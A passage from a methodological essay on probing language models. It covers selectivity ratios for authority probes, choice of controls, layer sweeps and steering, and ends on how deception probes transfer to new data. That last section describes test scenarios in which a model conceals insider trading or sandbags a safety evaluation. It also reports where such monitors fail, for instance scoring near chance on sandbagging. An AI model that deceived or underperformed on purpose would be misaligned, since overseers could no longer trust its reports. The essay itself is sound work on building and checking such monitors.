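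Adding prompts reduces the uncertainty slowly. If the control shift is 0.2, the researcher would need 1,800 prompts per condition to bring the standard error down to a third of that shift, and the Fieller interval would still run from 18 to 86. Reporting the ratio only when its interval is finite doesn't solve the problem either. Franz notes that this selection can make the real confidence level arbitrarily low.

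A simpler remedy is to invert the ratio. The control shift is 0.2/6.0, or 3%, of the authority shift, and inverting the Fieller set gives an interval from −10% to 16%. This interval is finite because the authority shift is clearly not zero. As the control shift shrinks towards zero, as it should for a good probe, the inverted ratio also approaches zero, whereas the selectivity ratio grows without limit and becomes harder to estimate.

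### The choice of control

In the example, one direction has a ratio of 30 against the first control, a sentence about the weather, and 3 against the second, a plumber making the same medical claim. The direction has no single "true" selectivity because each control tests something different. The first tests whether any extra text moves the score. The second tests whether job titles and endorsements move it, which is a much harder test. A reader who sees only the ratio can't tell which control was used.

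The eight aspirin prompts described earlier can produce an even wider range of ratios. With the invented effects used there, the tentative doctor scores 5, the tentative patient 3 and the neutral prompt 0, so the ratio of doctor to patient is 1.7. If a sentence about the weather scored 0.1, the ratio of doctor to weather would be 50. Only the comparison with the patient shows that most of the doctor's score comes from the endorsement.

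Kumar and Chopra's results for Gemma-4 show how this could happen in a real model. The directions they fitted on notes endorsing right answers and on notes endorsing wrong answers were almost identical (cosine about 0.99), and the pooled direction has a cosine of about 0.93 with a generic source-note direction. If an unattributed note shifted activations along the generic direction as far as a verified-source note shifts them along the pooled direction, the ratio would be only 1/0.93, or about 1.1. A control with no note at all could make the same direction look highly selective. But Gemma-4's answers depended strongly on the source. It gave the wrong answer about 21% of the time after an assertive note and 66% after a weakly phrased reference to a verified source.

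A role title can account for much of a probe's response too. *The Penlight Tightens* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) splits an authority prompt into five steps, starting with a bare role ("You are Alex, a senior infrastructure AI") and adding urgency and commands. The bare role produced 70% of the probe signal but only 22% of the change in behaviour. If the steps add up along one direction, using the bare role as the control for the full prompt would give a ratio of 1.4. Whether that ratio counts as a failure depends on how authority is defined, because "senior" already implies some.

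Shifts in opposite directions cancel when averaged across controls. If a plumber prompt raises the probe's score by 2 and a student prompt lowers it by 2, the average shift is zero, even though the probe responds to both. The average should therefore use absolute shifts, and the report should also give the largest one. With ten controls, one may show a large shift by chance even if the probe responds to none of them. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by widening each 95% interval from ±1.96 to ±2.81 standard errors.

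### A reported ratio of thirty to one

In June 2026, the independent researcher and blogger bigsnarfdude reported that a direction in the internal state of a 13-billion-parameter model responds "thirty times more strongly" to authority than to a control prompt. bigsnarfdude adds that people in the field are usually thrilled with a ratio of 3. This benchmark means little without a standard control, because a ratio of 3 against a closely matched prompt can be better evidence than a ratio of 30 against an unrelated one.

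The post does not give the formula, the number of prompts, the wording of the control or the spread of its scores, so the control shift behind the figure could be well measured or indistinguishable from zero, as in the worked example. bigsnarfdude also found the direction by sweeping every layer, which can favour layers where the control shift happens to be small. Suppose the authority shift is 6 at every layer and the true control shift is 0.5, so the true ratio is 12. With a standard error of 0.4, the measured control shift would fall between 0 and 0.2 at about one layer in eight, so about five layers of a 40-layer model would appear to have a ratio of 30 or more.

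The layer the claim refers to is also unclear. A caption places the direction at "layer 75", but the model has only 40 transformer blocks, according to bigsnarfdude's companion post, *The Detector-Controller Handshake*. The main text places the direction three-quarters of the way down, so "75" may be a percentage, which would mean layer 30. But a heading places it three layers before a component that the companion post locates at layer 37, which would mean layer 34.

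That component is an attention head, one of several units that make up a layer's attention step. bigsnarfdude first suspected that Head 26 made the model defer to doctors. The test used multiple-choice medical questions, each introduced by a senior physician in an emergency, and the physician's implied preference could contradict the right answer. Removing the head's contribution along a probe direction raised the probability of the right answer by 0.039, compared with 0.018 for an unrelated prompt about public transport. The head therefore seemed to respond mainly to authority, though the ratio of the two effects was only about 2.

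In a further control that changed the interpretation, bigsnarfdude computed the direction that separates cases where the model chose answer A from cases where it chose B, and measured how closely the head's output aligned with it on 235 items. The cosine was 0.235 with the authority introduction and 0.230 with a neutral one, so the head seems to help the model choose between answers whether or not an authority is present. The June post makes the stronger claim that the head's effect was identical for doctor and subway prompts, but it gives no numbers, and the companion post's figures differ (0.039 and 0.018). The companion post attributes the difference to another head contaminating the probe direction. The cosines are better evidence that the head is not specific to authority, although they describe its output rather than its effect on answers.

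In the companion post, a measure of how sharply activations change direction from one token to the next shifted eleven times as much for the authority introduction as for the transport control. bigsnarfdude points out that this test used one fixed introduction and was "effectively n=1". Rerunning the same prompt returns the same activations, so it cannot show how the result would vary with other wordings.

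Other posts on the same model give reasons for caution about the control and the denominator. In a post by bigsnarfdude (2026) that used 50 items per contrast, an unrelated transport contrast moved the mean activation by 278.6, more than the 204.1 for a medical-emergency contrast. These are total distances rather than shifts along one direction, so they don't contradict the thirty-fold claim, but they show that unrelated text can move this model's activations a long way.

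bigsnarfdude (2026), in *Talkie May 1 Retrospective*, compared the final model with its base version and found that one contrast had grown about a thousandfold, from 0.1 to 104.3. A value that rounds to 0.1 can lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15, so rounding alone leaves the ratio anywhere from about 700 to 2,100. Two authority contrasts in the final model peaked at 1.5 and 139.5, depending on the prompts. For the larger one, the shift was 13.7 times that of the base model, but the model changed its answer only about 2.2 times as often (37% against 17% of 30 items).

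bigsnarfdude deserves credit for testing and withdrawing some of the results in these posts. *The Penlight Tightens* describes a quantity that rose 53,000-fold between two training checkpoints. Four of the five mathematical functions tried in a follow-up showed no real spike. One of the four gave a ratio of infinity because its denominator was close to zero. No comparable check accompanies the ratio of 30, which remains an unreviewed claim worth replicating with published prompts and intervals.

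### What to report besides the ratio

The shifts themselves are more informative than their ratio, preferably in standard deviations of the score, with an interval and a named prompt for each. For the worked example, the report could look like this:

| Prompts compared with neutral | Shift | Shift in standard deviations | 95% interval in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor claim | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
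| Sentence about the weather | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Plumber who makes the same claim | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

The weather sentence has at most a modest effect, and the plumber has a clear one. The average control shift is 1.1, which gives a ratio of 5.5, while the plumber's larger shift gives a ratio of 3. The table also shows that some plumber prompts will score like doctor prompts, which readers could not tell from the ratio of 30 for the weather sentence. Measuring how often this happens in ordinary use requires realistic data as well as hand-written controls.

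These intervals assume 50 independent prompts. If the prompts use only five wordings, and half the variance in scores comes from the wording, the standard error of a shift rises from 0.4 to 0.94. The weather sentence's interval would then extend to about one standard deviation in either direction.

Naming the controls is useful even in a small test. The forum post *i built a public arena where people attack a pro human* describes a direction for human values in OLMo-3-32B and checks it against sentiment, length and a preference for action over passivity. In a further test with six pairs of equally assertive options, the kind option beat the cruel one every time. Six pairs are too few to establish much, since the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

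Random directions provide another comparison. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fits its direction to 16 pairs of prompts, tests it on four separate datasets and scores the same test prompts along random unit directions. Applied to authority, this comparison shows how large a shift an arbitrary direction would produce. The comparison should use the shifts rather than the ratios, because a random direction can have a large ratio even when both shifts are tiny, if the control shift is closer to zero. If authority and the control move the mean activation by equal distances in perpendicular directions, about 2% of random directions will have a ratio above 30 or below −30. If authority moves it five times as far as the control, the share is over 10%.

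bigsnarfdude considers random directions too lenient a comparison with few prompts and many dimensions, and compares the real shift with shifts from shuffled labels instead. The reason is that a difference-of-means direction also fits the noise in its own prompts. Take 5,120 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 2, and 50 prompts per group. Even if authority had no effect at all, the authority and neutral prompts would differ by about 29 along the fitted direction. Control prompts compared with the same neutral prompts would appear to shift by about 14, giving a ratio of 2 from noise alone. Real activations vary in fewer dimensions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but scoring new prompts in every condition, including the neutral one, avoids it.

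Dividing by the spread of random results can also mislead. bigsnarfdude's original criterion required an intervention's effect to be more than six standard deviations from the effects of random directions. The random directions had almost no effect, so two of three authority tests passed with a change of only about 0.001 in the probability of compliance. The revised criterion also requires a change of at least 0.02. A probe needs a similar minimum, since with enough prompts even a trivial authority shift will be many standard errors from zero.

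### Irrelevant sentences and negation

Researchers can also require a probe to pass a test on control prompts before they use it. Wu and Shi (2026) did this in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, a study of how Gemma 4 12B judges a whistleblower. In their scenario, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and either stays silent or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. The study used a separate probe for each of four possible motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and the intent to harm.

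Wu and Shi fitted the probes to 70 everyday events. Each event has four versions that differ only in the sentence giving the motive. They then put each probe's score $s$ on a fixed scale,

$$I=\frac{s-\mu_0}{\mu_1-\mu_0},$$

where $\mu_1$ is the mean score on texts that state the motive and $\mu_0$ the mean on texts that state an opposing one. A reading of 1 therefore corresponds to an explicit motive. This is also a ratio, but its denominator is the distance between two groups that the probe was trained to separate, so it is unlikely to be near zero.

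A layer entered the analysis only if it met these conditions:

- **Separation:** the probe distinguished texts with the motive from the others with an AUROC of at least 0.8 on events it had not seen.
- **Irrelevant sentence:** adding "Dr Bauer did this on a Tuesday afternoon" changed the mean reading by less than 0.2, even in the worst of the four versions of the story.
- **Negation:** for the intent to harm, the statement that Dr Bauer acted "although he did not want to harm Dr Schmitt" gave a mean reading below 0.5 in every version.

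The first condition matters because a probe that responds to nothing would pass the other two. For self-interest and the intent to harm, only layers 27 to 45 of the 48-layer model passed the tests. In the model without instruction tuning, no layer passed for self-interest or concern for others. Wu and Shi chose the layers in a pilot run, and all of them passed again with 200 new simulated respondents per version of the story.

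The thresholds are fairly lenient. A sentence that gave Dr Bauer a grudge raised the intent-to-harm reading by 0.24, and a reminder of his duty raised the duty reading by 0.16. An irrelevant sentence could therefore shift the reading by almost as much as a relevant one and still pass. A negated motive could also pass with a reading nearly half that of a stated one. The intent-to-harm probe had an advantage on the negation test, because its training data included negated motives labelled as lacking the motive.

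Wu and Shi also checked that the probes respond when a motive is present. Stating an intent to harm outright raised the reading of the probe for that motive to between 0.90 and 1.01. The probe for concern for others responded more weakly, reading only 0.23 when the story stated that Dr Bauer, who stayed silent, had that motive.

Wu and Shi computed their intervals by resampling the 70 events and refitting the probe each time, so the intervals reflect the number of events rather than the much larger number of prompts. The interval for the grudge effect of 0.24 ran from 0.11 to 0.41. Resampling the simulated respondents gave intervals of only ±0.01 to ±0.02, because a respondent's age or gender hardly affected the scores. A Fieller set for a fixed direction leaves out the error in fitting the direction, which refitting the probe takes into account.

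One of their behavioural tests shows why they were right not to report a selectivity ratio. The model completed a sentence explaining why another whistleblower had acted. The story included either a sentence about a grudge or an equally long one about moving an armchair. The table gives the percentage of completions that mentioned a wish to harm the colleagues.

| What the whistleblower did | Original story | Armchair sentence | Grudge sentence |
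|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed silent | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Reported internally | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| Reported to the authorities | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Went to a newspaper | 1 | 7 | 93 |

In the first three rows, the armchair sentence had no measured effect, so calculating a ratio would require dividing by zero. Only the last row, where the control performed worst, gives a finite ratio of (93 − 1)/(7 − 1), or about 15.

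The entry tests are easy to adapt for authority. A researcher can set the scale to 0 for patients and 1 for doctors who make the same claim, and score "I am writing this on a Tuesday afternoon" and "I am not a doctor". Suppose prompts without a role score 0.10, the Tuesday sentence scores 0.13 and the denial scores 0.67. The probe passes the irrelevant-sentence test with a shift of 0.03 but fails the negation test, probably because it responds to the word "doctor".

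## Finding the layer where a signal is strongest

A probe reads only one layer, so researchers choose the layer with a sweep, fitting and testing a separate probe at each layer to find where the signal is strongest. The highest score in a sweep may be partly due to chance. Even if the peak is real, it may not be the layer where the model computes the concept or where an intervention has the most effect.

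### Running the sweep

Suppose a model has 40 layers and the contrast set covers 100 questions, with several prompts per question. The researcher can then proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 20 questions, with all their prompts, for the final test.
2. Run the model once on every prompt and save the activation at the same token position after each layer.
3. Divide the other 80 questions into five folds of 16. At every layer, fit a probe on four folds and score it on the fifth, using the same folds throughout.
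4. Choose a layer by a rule fixed in advance, such as the highest average score.
5. Refit the probe at that layer on all 80 questions and score it once on the 20 set aside.

Using the same prompts and folds at every layer makes the comparison fairer, because an unusually hard question then lowers all the scores. If 20 questions are too few for a final test, each fifth of the data can serve as the test set in turn, with a separate sweep on the remaining four fifths. With four folds inside each sweep, this takes 5 × 4 × 40 = 800 fits, which is manageable because they all use saved activations. If the top-scoring layer varies widely across the five sweeps, the data doesn't identify a best layer.

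The same layer number can refer to different depths in different model implementations. Jiang found that a standard library records the residual stream before each layer in the Pythia models but after each layer in Mamba. The last vector in Pythia's list, unlike the others, has also passed through the model's final normalisation. In Mamba, saving only one of the two parts that a layer returns gives the residual stream from one layer too early. The resulting error was 31% of the vector's length in the middle of the model and over 90% at either end.

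### Comparing scores across layers

Activation vectors often get longer with depth because each layer adds to the residual stream. If every layer added an independent random vector of length 10, the typical length would be about 32 after 10 layers and 63 after 40. Real layers don't add independent vectors, so the researcher should measure the lengths. Longer activations produce larger projections even if the concept accounts for the same share of the vector. The table gives an invented example.

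| | Layer 10 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score with a doctor claim | 3 | 12 |
| Mean score without it | 1 | 4 |
| Shift | 2 | 8 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 0.5 | 4 |
| Mean length of the activations | 20 | 100 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 4 | 2 |
| Shift as a share of the length | 10% | 8% |
| AUROC, if scores are normally distributed | 0.998 | 0.92 |

The raw shift is four times as large at layer 30, but the probe separates the two groups better at layer 10. For detection, the researcher should therefore compare shifts measured in standard deviations, or use AUROC, which doesn't change when all scores at a layer are multiplied by the same positive number.

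For steering, the share of the activation's length is more useful. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so the effect of an added vector depends roughly on its length relative to the activation's. A vector of length 8 is 40% as long as a typical activation at layer 10 and 8% as long at layer 30. This measure can mislead if a few very large coordinates account for most of the activation's length.

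Wu and Shi's scale, which sets the two group means to 0 and 1, shows whether a control prompt, such as the plumber's claim, moves the score more at one layer than at another. It can't identify the best layer, because it makes the shift equal to 1 at every layer.

Activation scale also affects logistic regression probes. If activations are five times as long, weights one fifth the size give the same scores, and a penalty on squared weights becomes 25 times smaller. The same penalty setting therefore restrains the probe less at late layers, where activations are longer. Jiang avoids this by standardising each layer's activations with that layer's training data. Penalty strength still matters, since an overly strong penalty lowered accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418.

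### How much the best layer gains by luck

Suppose the true accuracy is 0.80 at all 40 layers. With 178 independent held-out prompts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{178}}=0.03.$$

If a probe's true accuracy is 0.80 at each of 40 layers, and the measured accuracies have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best layer will appear to have an accuracy of about $0.80+2.16\times0.03=0.865$, although it is no better than the others. This is because the largest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean.

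In practice the errors are correlated, because the same prompts are hard at many layers and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If every pair of layers has errors with correlation $r$, the expected gain from luck is

$$2.16\times0.03\times\sqrt{1-r}.$$

Searching over five token positions as well raises the number of candidates to 200 and the factor from 2.16 to 2.75.

| Search | Gain, independent errors | Gain, correlation of 0.75 |
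|---|---|---|
| One layer, chosen in advance | 0 | 0 |
| 40 layers | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| 40 layers and five positions | 0.082 | 0.041 |

These figures apply when all layers are equally good. If one layer had a true accuracy of 0.95 and the rest 0.80, it would be chosen almost every time, and chance would barely inflate its measured accuracy. The final test in the procedure above removes the bias in either case, because its questions weren't used to choose the layer. It can't guarantee that the chosen layer is the best.

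The same problem affects sweeps of interventions. Kumar and Chopra added their authority direction to neutral prompts at various layers and strengths, and counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong one. In Gemma-4, the best setting changed 10.6% of answers, but only 1.7% in a rerun. Luck in the search could explain much of the drop, though the two runs may have differed in other ways. They also checked their results in four other models on held-out halves of the data, and 46 of 48 measurements were within 3.5 percentage points of the reference values. This is only partly reassuring, because some checks used different layers or strengths from the main experiments.

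Kumar and Chopra handled the selection better when they tuned a rival steering method. They fitted its direction on 800 questions, chose the layer and one of nine strengths on another 200, and reported the effect on 512 new ones.

### What later layers carry forward

Suppose layer 8 adds a vector for the doctor claim and no later layer cancels it. A probe can then read the claim at every layer from 8 to 40, although the later layers only carry it forward. Accuracy may peak at layer 30, for instance if layers in between remove something that interferes with the signal.

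To see which layers contribute, the researcher can fit a direction $s$ at one layer, say 20, and keep it fixed. The score is then a sum of what each layer added:

$$s\cdot h_{20}=s\cdot h_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{20}s\cdot(h_\ell-h_{\ell-1}).$$

If the difference between doctor and patient prompts along $s$ is 0.2 after layer 7, 4.2 after layer 8 and 5.0 after layer 20, then layer 8 contributed 4.0 of the 5.0. This comparison misses any earlier layer that encodes the claim along a different direction.

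The token position also affects what a layer sweep measures. A probe at the last position can't detect a claim to be a doctor until attention has copied information about it from earlier in the prompt. The first layer where the probe works is therefore where the information reached that position, which may be well after the layer where the model first represented the claim at the word "doctor". Probing every layer at both positions can distinguish these two layers.

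#### The belief layer

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, proposed a way to find the layer that forms a concept rather than one that merely retains it. At each layer they fitted a difference-of-means direction and computed the mean score $\bar z^+_\ell$ of the examples with the concept. The "belief layer" is where this mean rises most steeply,

$$L_b=\arg\max_\ell\,\big(\bar z^+_\ell-\bar z^+_{\ell-1}\big),$$

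among layers whose accuracy is close to the maximum. They applied this to four concepts in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Concept | Belief layer, Gemma | Belief layer, Llama | Accuracy there, Gemma (%) | Accuracy there, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 22 | 14 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Sentiment | 21 | 15 | 80.1 | 63.0 |
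| Reasoning | 15 | 9 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| Truthfulness | 14 | 1 | 88.2 | 55.2 |

Palit and colleagues then traced which internal features contributed to the probe score at these layers and which contributed to the next token. For toxicity in Gemma, removing the features that contributed only to the probe score lowered the score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token in every case and barely affected the score. This is good evidence that the probe score and the next token depend on partly different features. It doesn't show that the belief layer is a better choice than the most accurate layer, because Palit and colleagues ran these interventions only at belief layers.

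The method worked poorly on reasoning, where the probe had to distinguish multi-step questions from questions that need a single fact. In Gemma, the score fell below its starting value at layers 6 to 14 and recovered at layer 15, so the steepest rise only reversed an earlier drop. At layer 15, every test prompt had a negative score, with a mean of −21.4, and removing the probe's features raised the score instead of lowering it. Palit and colleagues attribute this to weak encoding of the concept in these prompts. Alternatively, the sign of a raw projection may have little meaning. If the two groups averaged −20 and −30, a threshold of −25 could separate them well even if every score were negative.

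The definition also uses raw scores, apparently without correcting for the norm of the activations. Toxicity scores averaged 102.5 in Gemma and 0.43 in Llama, although the probes were almost equally accurate. And because it uses only examples with the concept, a change that raises scores equally for examples with and without it looks like the formation of a concept. Using the steepest rise in the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, would fix both problems.

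The toxicity results also cast doubt on whether a concept forms at its belief layer. Gemma's belief layer for toxicity is 22, but probes could detect toxicity at early layers. Two features from the first layer, which respond to insults and slurs, helped predict the probe's score throughout the model, so much of the signal at layer 22 may have come from the first layer. For truthfulness in Llama, the method chose layer 1, where the probe was barely better than guessing and removing its features had almost no effect on the score. Requiring a minimum probe accuracy would have excluded that layer.

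### When several layers are perfect

A sweep can't rank layers that all score 100%. Jiang trained small sequence models to track how deeply brackets are nested, and in every architecture the probes reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. The "best" layer then depended on chance differences between training runs. For a four-layer Mamba, the sweep selected layer 2 in two runs and layer 3 in two others. Removing the probe's direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3. Averaging the four runs would have made this difference between layers look like inconsistency between the models.

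Jiang picks the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum. This rule gives a definite answer and identifies roughly where the concept first becomes readable. With only a few hundred test prompts, 0.5 points is much smaller than the noise, so a tolerance of one standard error of the difference between layers would be more sensible.

Kumar and Chopra also found several nearby layers and positions tied at an AUROC of 1.0, and chose among them by the size of the effect on the model's answers. This rule suits a researcher who wants to intervene on the model, but the effect then has to be measured again on new prompts because it was already used to choose the layer.

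### Where removal costs most

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the one where removing its direction does the most damage. Jiang fine-tuned three pretrained models on the bracket task and measured both probe accuracy and damage across layers. The table gives the accuracy lost as a percentage of the model's above-chance accuracy, averaged over four training runs, with the standard deviation between runs. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 11 is the last in Pythia-160M and layer 23 is the last in the other two.

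| Model | Most accurate probe | Cost of removal there | Layer where removal costs most | Cost there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | layer 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | layer 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Mamba-130M | layer 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | layer 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |
| Pythia-410M | layer 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | layer 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |

The contrast between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing its direction is clearest in Mamba-130M, where the last-layer probe was 99.0% accurate but removing its direction had almost no effect. After one direction is removed, the concept can usually still be read along others, as Jiang found by refitting probes. The effect of removing a direction therefore measures how sensitive the model is to losing that direction, not whether it depends on the information.

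The gap in Pythia-160M is less convincing. Its probes were at or near their maximum from layer 6 onwards, so layer 11 was the peak by only a tiny margin. Under Jiang's rule for ties, the chosen layer was between 6 and 10, depending on the training run, and that range includes the layer where removal did the most damage. In Mamba-130M the same rule gives layers 20 to 23, still above layer 19. The large variation between runs also makes the exact removal peaks uncertain, especially in Pythia-410M.

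The gap also did not appear on the other two tasks, tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones and combining a series of permutations. In Pythia-160M, both peaks were at the last layer. In Mamba-130M, removing the probe direction did not do clearly more damage than removing a random direction at any layer. A researcher studying authority should therefore sweep the layers separately for detection and intervention instead of assuming that one peaks at an earlier layer than the other.

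### Layers chosen for authority

Kumar and Chopra chose separate layers for fitting, adding and removing the authority direction. They also added it during longer dialogues in which a user kept repeating a false claim.

| Model | Fitting: layer and position | Adding | Removing | Adding in dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5, endorsed answer | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18, end of the endorsement | 16 | 16 | 12 |
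| OLMo-2-32B | 16, answer position | 16 | 10 | 22 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 5, start of the endorsement | 15 | 15 | 22 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22, within the endorsement | 15 | 18 | 24 |

The AUROC measured how well each layer separated prompts that contain a source's note from prompts that don't, a difference so obvious that many layers scored perfectly. The choice among those layers then depended on which intervention worked best, so the earlier layer chosen for Qwen3.5 doesn't establish that it represents authority much earlier than Gemma-4 does. A harder contrast, such as a physician and a student endorsing the same answer, would probably give scores below 1.0 and a more informative comparison of layers.

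The best layer is uncertain even within one model. In Kumar and Chopra's main sweep of Qwen3.5, layer 2 came out best, and adding the direction there changed 16.1% of answers. But adding it at layer 5 with half the strength changed 31% in a held-out check. They could not reconstruct the earlier run behind that comparison, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Another of their directions, for the difference between a source and a user, had the expected effect at all five nearby layers they tested in each of three models. This suggests that a range of layers works for that direction, and that reporting a single layer overstates how precisely its location is known.

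### Predicting where steering works

Sweeping an intervention over every layer takes many more runs of the model than sweeping a probe. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested a cheaper way to choose the layer, based on a method called the logit lens. A language model normally applies a final normalisation and an output matrix $W_U$ to its last activation, which gives a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies these same steps to an earlier layer. Billa's measure is the share of prompts for which the correct answer $t_i$ already has the highest score:

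$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{i:\ \arg\max_v\,\big[W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big]_v=t_i\Big\}.$$

For "Paris is the capital of", for example, the top token would have to be "France". The measure needs no training.

In Gemma-2-2B, it was zero at layers 0 to 15 for all five kinds of prompt and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Billa then used a difference-of-means direction to steer the model towards one chosen answer for each kind of prompt, and measured how much that answer's probability increased. The table compares four ways of choosing the layer for the three kinds of prompt with enough examples to train a probe.

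| Prompts | Best layer in a full sweep | Logit lens | Most accurate trained probe | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences, such as days of the week | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.066 |

The logit lens identified the best layer in all three cases, while the trained probe failed badly on sequences. But always steering at the second-to-last layer worked almost as well as using the logit lens. The logit lens column excludes the final layer, where the method is unreliable. If included, that layer would have been selected for geography, with only 0.1% of the best effect. Across layers, the measure and the steering effect had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87, partly because both increase with depth. After accounting for depth, the pooled correlation was 0.51.

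The trained probes had an accuracy above 93% at every layer. Billa attributes this to the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions, which are enough to separate any two groups. So many dimensions would explain a perfect fit to the training data, but not high accuracy on held-out prompts. Unequal group sizes are a more likely explanation, at least for the sequence prompts. Only 10 of these 433 prompts had the chosen answer, "November". If the probe's task was to pick them out, as the description suggests, always guessing "no" would be 98% accurate. Comparing the layers by AUROC would be a fairer test.

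In another experiment, Billa tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. How well a direction separated the two groups did predict where steering would work, with a correlation of 0.945 across layers. Separation can therefore be a useful guide when it varies between layers and the groups are balanced.

The logit lens is harder to apply to authority, because authority isn't a possible next token. For "Is aspirin an antibiotic?", the researcher could track "Yes" and "No", but this would show where the answer emerges, not where the doctor's claim begins to influence it. An authority direction may have to act before the answer emerges, so that later layers can use it to choose the answer. Kumar and Chopra's results for Qwen3.5 fit this explanation, because adding the direction worked at layers 2 and 5 of at least 49. In the models Billa tested, factual answers emerged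 only in roughly the last quarter of the layers. For steering authority, it is therefore safer to test interventions at a range of layers, using separate tuning prompts, than to rely on the logit lens.

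## Testing probes on new data and counting false alarms

A probe can pass every test on its own contrast set and still fail on prompts that someone else wrote. The author of a contrast set chooses its wording, its topics and an interpretation of the concept, and the held-out prompts share these choices. Splitting by template removes only some of this overlap. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured the drop in performance using ten deception datasets. Probes fitted to part of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A probe fitted to a simple set of honest and deceptive instructions averaged only 0.689.

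Deception probes are the best-studied case because several groups have published both probes and test sets. The same kind of test would work for authority probes. A researcher could fit a probe to the eight aspirin openings, then use it to score Joswin and colleagues' medical hints or Kumar and Chopra's source notes.

### A deception probe and its threshold

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, fitted a logistic regression to activations from pairs of prompts. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, one prompt in each pair tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The researcher then inserts the same factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's answer to both. The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions using the activations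 at the answer's tokens. The training data omits the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply detect whether the completed statement is true.

The test scenarios were much richer than these pairs. In one, the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on both, which is impressive for a probe fitted to one-line facts.

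Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the probe's threshold using ordinary chat responses. This method needs no examples of deception, because nearly every alarm on ordinary chat is false. With 1,000 chat responses, for example, a threshold just below the tenth-highest score flags ten of them, a false positive rate of 1%. Ten alarms are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

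The false positive rate also applies only to traffic that resembles the chat data. Natarajan and colleagues found that this kind of probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Suppose it flags half of all stories, and stories make up 1% of the chat data. Stories then account for half of the 1% false positive rate. On a writing platform where stories make up 20% of the traffic, the probe would flag more than 10% of all responses at the same threshold.

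### The same method on ten datasets

Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, and had it generate its own honest and deceptive responses. The AUROC ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, to 0.374, on questions about known facts where the model is under pressure to lie. On sandbagging it was 0.518, close to chance. The different model may explain part of the drop from the original result, but a researcher relying on the published figure would not have expected it.

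An AUROC of 0.374 means honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the prompt tells the model to play a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie.

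They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and token selections. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance and the layer explained only 2.7%, though they tried only three layers. They therefore wrote separate instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as concealment and bluffing. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797.

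Some of this gain is luck, because each winning pair was chosen on the same data used to score it. A further test, which split each dataset in half, suggests that part of the gain is real. The pair that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On synthetic examples of a known type of deception, the pair matching that type beat the generic pair in 12 of 16 cases.

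Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should choose a probe for the specific type of deception they are worried about. That seems reasonable, but their claim that matched probes substantially reduce false positives goes further than the evidence. Their example is the dataset of known facts, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. Even at 0.697, an honest answer outscores a lie in about 30% of pairs, and an AUROC doesn't give the false positive rate at any one threshold.

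### Role-play and obedience

A test set built by other people can have its own confounds. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked three models factual questions under two kinds of system prompt. One made the model a helpful assistant, and the other gave it one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. With about 100 questions per persona, this produced 8,916 responses. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes they tested separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

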